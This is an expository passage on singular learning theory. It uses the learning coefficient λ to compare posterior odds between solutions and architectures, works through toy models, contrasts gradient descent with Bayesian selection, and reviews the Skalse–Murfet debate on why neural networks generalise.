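Nagayasu and Watanabe tested the bounds using 4-by-4 images in two classes. The true network had two convolutional layers, the second with two filters. The learner's networks had four filters per layer, and they sampled each network ten times with Langevin dynamics. The table compares n times the measured generalization error with the bound on λ.

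| Convolutional layers | n × error (standard error) | Bound on λ | Half the number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.0 (1.9) | 13 | 25 |
| 3, no skip connections | 10.0 (0.9) | 32 | 99 |
| 4, no skip connections | 58.4 (2.3) | 51 | 173 |
| 3, with skip connections | 11.4 (2.3) | 13 | 99 |
| 4, with skip connections | 15.6 (1.2) | 13 | 173 |

All the measured values are well below half the number of weights, and with skip connections they don't rise much with depth. But three of the five are above the bound, and the value for four layers without skip connections exceeds it by about three standard errors. Without skip connections, the value for three layers is lower than the value for two, which Nagayasu and Watanabe attribute to the sampler. Each skip connection in the experiment spans only one convolution, so there is no inner layer to switch off and the explanation above doesn't apply.

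Both theoretical results are upper bounds, so they don't settle the comparison either. The exact λ might not grow with depth even without skip connections.

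## Which solution the posterior prefers under each architecture

We can use λ to compare two solutions in one architecture or one solution across two architectures, and the two comparisons are easy to confuse. At the zero map, for example, a linear network with four 4-by-4 matrices has λ = 5, while a single free matrix has λ = 8, so if the zero map is true, the data are more probable under the deep network. To find out whether the posterior in either architecture prefers the zero map to some other map, we have to compare the values of λ for both maps in that architecture.

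### Two solutions in one architecture

Take two solutions and draw a small region of weight space around each. The posterior probability of a region is proportional to the integral of the likelihood over it, weighted by the prior. Minus the log of this integral is the region's local free energy. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, notes that it has the same expansion as the full free energy, but with the region's own learning coefficient. Subtracting one expansion from the other gives the posterior odds of solution 1 against solution 2:

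odds = C · e^(−n(L₁ − L₂)) · n^(λ₂ − λ₁) · (log n)^(m₁ − m₂)

L₁ and L₂ are the two solutions' average losses on the data. The factor C collects the bounded terms, which depend on the prior density, the shape of the fibre and the noise in the sample.

If both solutions fit equally well and have the same multiplicity, the odds in favor of the one with the smaller λ grow like n to the power of the difference in λ. *Patterning* (2026) calls this effect "internal model selection". When the difference is small, the odds grow slowly. With a difference of 1/4, doubling the data raises them by only 19%.

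In regression, two solutions fit every possible sample equally well only if they give the same outputs on all the training inputs. The choice between them therefore matters only for inputs that the training data don't cover.

### A toy problem with two solutions

The following model has two inputs and one slope θ:

y = θ(1 − θ)x₁ + θx₂ + noise

In the training data, x₂ is always zero, x₁ varies with an average square of 1, and the target outputs are pure noise. The model's predictions on these inputs depend only on θ(1 − θ), so θ = 0 and θ = 1 fit the data equally well. But on a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model predicts 0 if θ = 0 and 1 if θ = 1.

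Now let θ be a, a² or a² + b² + c², with each weight uniform between −2 and 2. The error θ(1 − θ) is approximately θ near θ = 0 and 1 − θ near θ = 1, so the values of λ from the one-slope models apply at both solutions.

| θ | λ at θ = 0 | λ at θ = 1 | Odds at n = 10,000 | Odds at n = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| a² | 1/4 | 1/2 | 8.6 to 1 for θ = 0 | 86 to 1 for θ = 0 |
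| a² + b² + c² | 3/4 | 1/2 | 24 to 1 for θ = 1 | 243 to 1 for θ = 1 |

To get the constants, suppose the noise in the sample favours neither sign of θ(1 − θ). The likelihood near each solution is proportional to e^(−nh²/2), where h is the distance of θ from the solution. For θ = a², the induced density is 1/(4√θ). Integrating the likelihood against it gives 0.54 · n^(−1/4) near θ = 0 and 0.63 · n^(−1/2) near θ = 1, so the odds for θ = 0 are 0.86 · n^(1/4). The same calculation for the three squares gives odds of 2.4 · n^(1/4) for θ = 1.

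At n = 10,000, the average prediction for the new input is 0.5 with θ = a, 0.11 with θ = a² and 0.96 with θ = a² + b² + c². The training data contain no information about which prediction is right. More data of the same kind make the last two learners more confident, but in opposite directions, because their architectures induce different priors on θ.

Noise changes the odds by a bounded factor, but that factor can still outweigh the effect of λ. With θ = a², the slope can't go below 0, but it can go slightly above 1, where θ(1 − θ) is negative. If the best-fitting value of θ(1 − θ) is two standard errors below zero, the odds for θ = 0 at n = 10,000 fall from 8.6 to 0.63. About 2% of samples have noise this strong in that direction. With the same noise at n = 100 million, the odds for θ = 0 are 6.3.

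### When one solution fits better

A few informative examples can reverse these preferences. Suppose θ = 1 is true and we add training examples with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. Each one lowers the log odds for θ = 0 by ½ on average. With θ = a², five such examples are enough to outweigh the odds of 8.6 at n = 10,000, and nine are enough for the odds of 86 at n = 100 million.

*Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research* (2024) approximates the free energy as the smallest value of n · loss + λ log n among the local solutions. A fixed difference in loss per data point adds an amount proportional to n, which eventually exceeds any difference in λ log n. At small n, a solution that fits worse but has a lower λ can have the smallest value. If so, the posterior jumps to a better-fitting solution as n grows. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) calls the value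 of n at which it jumps the critical sample size.

Suppose one solution has λ = 5 and a second has λ = 8, but the first has a loss higher by 0.001 per data point. If we ignore C and the multiplicities, the two are equally probable when 0.001n = 3 log n, at n ≈ 31,000. The odds favour the first by about 45 million to one at n = 10,000, and the second by about 10²⁸ to one at n = 100,000. If the loss difference is only 0.0001, the crossover is at n ≈ 386,000. With a difference of 0.001, a constant term of 5 in favour of the second solution would move the crossover from 31,000 to about 25,000.

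This formula does not apply to low-rank approximations in a linear network. Suppose that the true 4-by-4 map is invertible, with λ = 8. The zero map has λ = 5 when it is the true map. When another map is true, some of the weights around the zero map fit better than it does, so we can't treat it as a competing solution with λ = 5 and a higher loss.

The network y = abx with a true slope of 1 shows the problem. Near a = b = 0, the loss gap is ½(ab − 1)² ≈ ½ − ab. Increasing both weights together lowers it, so the origin is a saddle point, not a local minimum. The weights near the origin with a loss gap below ½ + ε include the two quadrants where ab is positive, so their volume doesn't shrink to zero as ε does.

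According to Levine, how to define a suitable coefficient at such saddles is an open problem. One candidate uses the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. For y = abx, this condition is approximately |ab| < ε, which gives an exponent of 1, twice the λ of slope zero when zero is the true slope.

### One solution in two architectures

When two architectures compute the same true function, the loss term is the same in both free energies. The difference between them is

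F₁ − F₂ = (λ₁ − λ₂) log n − (m₁ − m₂) log log n + bounded terms

For the zero 4-by-4 map at depths 1 and 4, this gives 3 log n. At n = 1,000 it is about 21 nats (units of the natural logarithm), so the data are about a billion times more probable under the deeper network. If the two architectures have equal prior probability, the posterior odds are also about a billion to one in favor of the deeper network.

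The log log n term can change a close ranking. At depth 3, the zero map has λ = 5.5 and m = 3. At n = 1,000, its advantage over a free matrix is 2.5 log n + 2 log log n, or 21.1 nats, while the zero map's advantage at depth 4 is 20.7 nats. Counting only these two terms, depth 4 has the larger advantage only above n ≈ 5,500.

Extra weights don't always affect the comparison. *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (Rao, 2026) studies linear regression in which only r combinations of the d weights affect the output. In that model, λ = r/2 regardless of d. The probability of the data has an exact formula, so the experiments could test approximations to it directly, starting from n = 50. The error of BIC grew with log n when r was below d, while the error of the approximation that uses λ stayed nearly constant.

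Rao concludes that λ depends only on the set of distributions a model can express. This holds for redundant linear coordinates, but not for nonlinear changes of weights such as θ = a³.

### How much the bounded terms can matter

The gap of 21 nats leaves out the bounded terms, which depend on the scale of the prior. Narrowing the range of the free matrix's 16 weights from between −1 and 1 to between −s and s multiplies the prior density at the zero map by s^(−16). At s = 0.27, this factor is about a billion, which cancels the deep network's advantage at n = 1,000. To cancel the advantage at n = 1,000,000, s would have to shrink to 0.075.

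Depth can strongly affect the probability of the data even when λ doesn't depend on depth. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2022) derives exact formulas for linear networks with one output. Every nonzero map to a single output has full rank, so λ is half the number of inputs at any depth.

When the data are noise-free and there are fewer data points than input dimensions, many maps fit exactly. The data determine the map along the directions that the training inputs span. Across architectures, the posterior differs only in the expected size of the map along the other directions. Without hidden layers, the data give no information about this size, because the map's responses along different directions are independent under the prior. With hidden layers, these responses are dependent, so a large response along the observed directions makes a large response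 along the others more likely.

The prior gives each weight a Gaussian distribution with variance σ² divided by the number of units that feed into its layer. The standard choice is σ² = 1. Let ν be the squared length of the full map as estimated from the data. The table gives only the leading terms of Hanin and Zlokapa's formula, for 100 data points, hidden layers of width 100 and ν = 4.

| Hidden layers | Squared length inferred for the other directions, scaled to the full map | Log probability lost with σ² = 1 | σ² that removes the loss |
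|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 81 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 31 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 14 | 1.41 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 5 | 1.15 |

With σ² = 1, a deeper network infers a squared length closer to 4 and gives the data a higher probability. Hanin and Zlokapa find that the best depth is proportional to the width, and that a network of fixed depth gives the data a probability exponentially smaller in the width. But tuning σ² to the data removes this disadvantage at any depth and gives the same predictions. Their argument for depth therefore applies when the learner must fix the prior before seeing the data. It also concerns a different limit from the λ log n rule, because the number of inputs grows with the number of data points.

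### A true function close to a simpler one

A low λ at one function can also raise the error at functions near it. *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, by Watanabe and Amari, compares a model with N coefficients, each the product of a shared weight a and its own weight b_j, with a regular model in which each coefficient is a free weight. When the true coefficients are all zero, the expected generalization error is 1/(2n) for the product model and N/(2n) for the regular one.

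They then moved the true coefficients away from zero, to a vector of length c/√n. At this distance, the data never rule out zero, however large n is. The product model has the larger error when c is above 2.8 with two coefficients, and when c is between 3.8 and 6.8 with three. With four or more, its error is always smaller. The excess is modest, at about 3% for two coefficients and c = 4, according to their approximation for large c.

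The prior on the coefficients explains this pattern. The product form induces a density on the coefficient vector v proportional to |v|^(−(N−1)) near zero, which pulls estimates towards zero. This helps when the true v is zero, but can do harm when it is only close to zero.

Watanabe and Amari also show that the model with the lowest free energy may not have the lowest error. With N = 4 and c = 4, a model that always predicts zero has an error of c²/(2n) = 8/n, while the product model's error is below 2/n. Yet for large enough n, the zero model has the lower free energy, because its poor fit adds about 8 nats in total, while the product model has a penalty of ½ log n. Ignoring constants, the penalty exceeds 8 nats only when n is above about nine million.

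*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* objects that real weight matrices may have no clear boundary between zero and nonzero singular values. In its examples from trained networks, the i-th singular value falls roughly like i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.5). With an exponent of 0.4, the 100th value is 0.16 and the 200th is 0.12. The λ of a low-rank map applies only if the singular values up to some rank are far above 1/√n and the rest are far below it. The post reports that the resulting prediction is wrong even about how the free energy grows with n. It also gives a more general reason: the theory holds the number of weights fixed while n grows, and the sample size it needs may be exponential in that number.

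### What gradient descent selects

In practice, networks are trained by gradient descent, not by sampling from a posterior. In the toy problem, we can work out the results of both. The loss gap is ½θ²(1 − θ)², which has a peak at θ = ½, between the two solutions. In all three architectures, gradient descent with small steps goes to θ = 0 if θ starts below ½ and to θ = 1 if it starts above. The table assumes that the starting weights are uniform between −2 and 2.

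| θ | Gradient descent reaches θ = 0 | Posterior probability near θ = 0, n = 10,000 | The same, n = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 63% | 50% | 50% |
| a² | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| a² + b² + c² | 2% | 4% | 0.4% |

The chance that gradient descent finds a given solution depends on how much of the starting region leads to it, which doesn't change as n grows. The solution's posterior probability depends on how much weight space lies within about 1/√n of it. With three squares, the more likely solution is the same for gradient descent and the posterior, but with θ = a² it differs.

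Gradient descent on small batches can behave differently because its noise can move the weights between solutions. Levine regards it as a central open question whether the geometry behind λ also predicts which solutions gradient descent reaches.

### The dispute over generalisation

Neural networks often generalise well, although they can express many functions that fit the training data and fail elsewhere. Some introductions to singular learning theory suggest an explanation: the posterior concentrates on solutions with low λ, these are simple functions, and simple functions generalise. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, rejects this explanation because low λ need not go with simplicity. Skalse's example is a model of polynomials with 15 weights:

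f(x) = w₁ + w₂w₃x + w₄w₅w₆x² + w₇w₈w₉w₁₀x³ + w₁₁w₁₂w₁₃w₁₄w₁₅x⁴

The learner sees a single data point, x = 1 and y = 1. The constant function 1 and the function x⁴ both fit it. According to Skalse, x⁴ has the lowest λ, so the learner would favour a complicated function over a simple one.

The example doesn't work as stated. If x is always 1, only the sum of the coefficients matters. Changing w₁ always changes this sum, so λ is 1/2 at every setting of the weights that fits. If x covers an interval, each coefficient matters separately. A product of distinct weights has λ = 1/2 at every value, so each coefficient contributes 1/2 whether or not it is zero, and every polynomial inside the model's range has λ = 5/2. The multiplicity is 11 for the constant 1 and 7 for x⁴, so the posterior favours the constant.

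The solution the posterior prefers can still depend on the architecture. In the toy problem, the posterior favours θ = 1 over θ = 0 when θ = a² + b² + c², although most people would call zero the simpler function. With θ = a², it favours θ = 0 on the same data.

Daniel Murfet, who works on singular learning theory, agreed in the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that such models exist. Murfet takes λ to measure how hard it is to refine a nearly correct setting in a particular model, not the complexity of a function in itself. Murfet also separated the question of how a model with more weights than it needs can generalise at all from the question of why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to explaining the first, if its large-n limit and Bayesian learner are good enough approximations, but doesn't yet explain the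 second. Skalse accepted this as an accurate statement of the criticism.

Skalse's post claims that the theory ignores the prior and the parameter-function map. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* objects that λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and that map, and that the Bayesian generalization error is about λ/n. Foré is right about the definition of λ, but the theorem holds for any map that meets its conditions, whether or not that map favours functions that occur in the world. The theorem also covers only new inputs from the training distribution. In the toy problem, the error on such inputs tends to zero in all three architectures, while their predictions for x₂ = 1 remain far apart.

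To explain generalisation, we therefore also need to know which functions have a low λ in real networks. Exact values give part of the answer. In a tanh network with four units, λ is 1 for the zero function, 5/3 for tanh(x) and 4 for a typical function that needs all four units. One reply to Skalse used this kind of pattern to argue that networks favour functions that a smaller network could compute. Skalse answered that this helps explain generalisation only if real data resemble the output of small networks, which is an empirical claim that calculating λ cannot establish.

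Skalse prefers the explanation that random weights produce functions with short descriptions far more often than complicated ones, and that training behaves roughly like a random choice among the weights that fit the data. Another reply pointed out that this is close to the definition of λ. Both explanations rely on the prior that the architecture induces on functions, but Skalse's uses the probability of a function directly, while λ describes only the limit of small tolerances. λ can therefore be misleading when there is little data, as it was for the chain of ten weights.

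Whether the limit is useful at realistic sample sizes is partly an empirical question. Murfet reported that the free energy formula worked surprisingly well at fairly small n in the toy model of superposition, but left open whether it would do so for large language models. Murfet also sees a wider gap between gradient descent and Bayesian learning than Skalse, the critic, does.

Another defence compares λ with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. That length also depends on the choice of programming language, but changing the language changes it by at most a constant. The reply that made this comparison included a conjecture that a similar rule might link the values of λ in different architectures. Skalse objected that such a bound could hold trivially, since λ has a maximum and a minimum in each model. The toy problem rules out the stronger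 rule that every architecture ranks functions in the same order, because θ = a² and θ = a² + b² + c² rank 0 and 1 in opposite orders.
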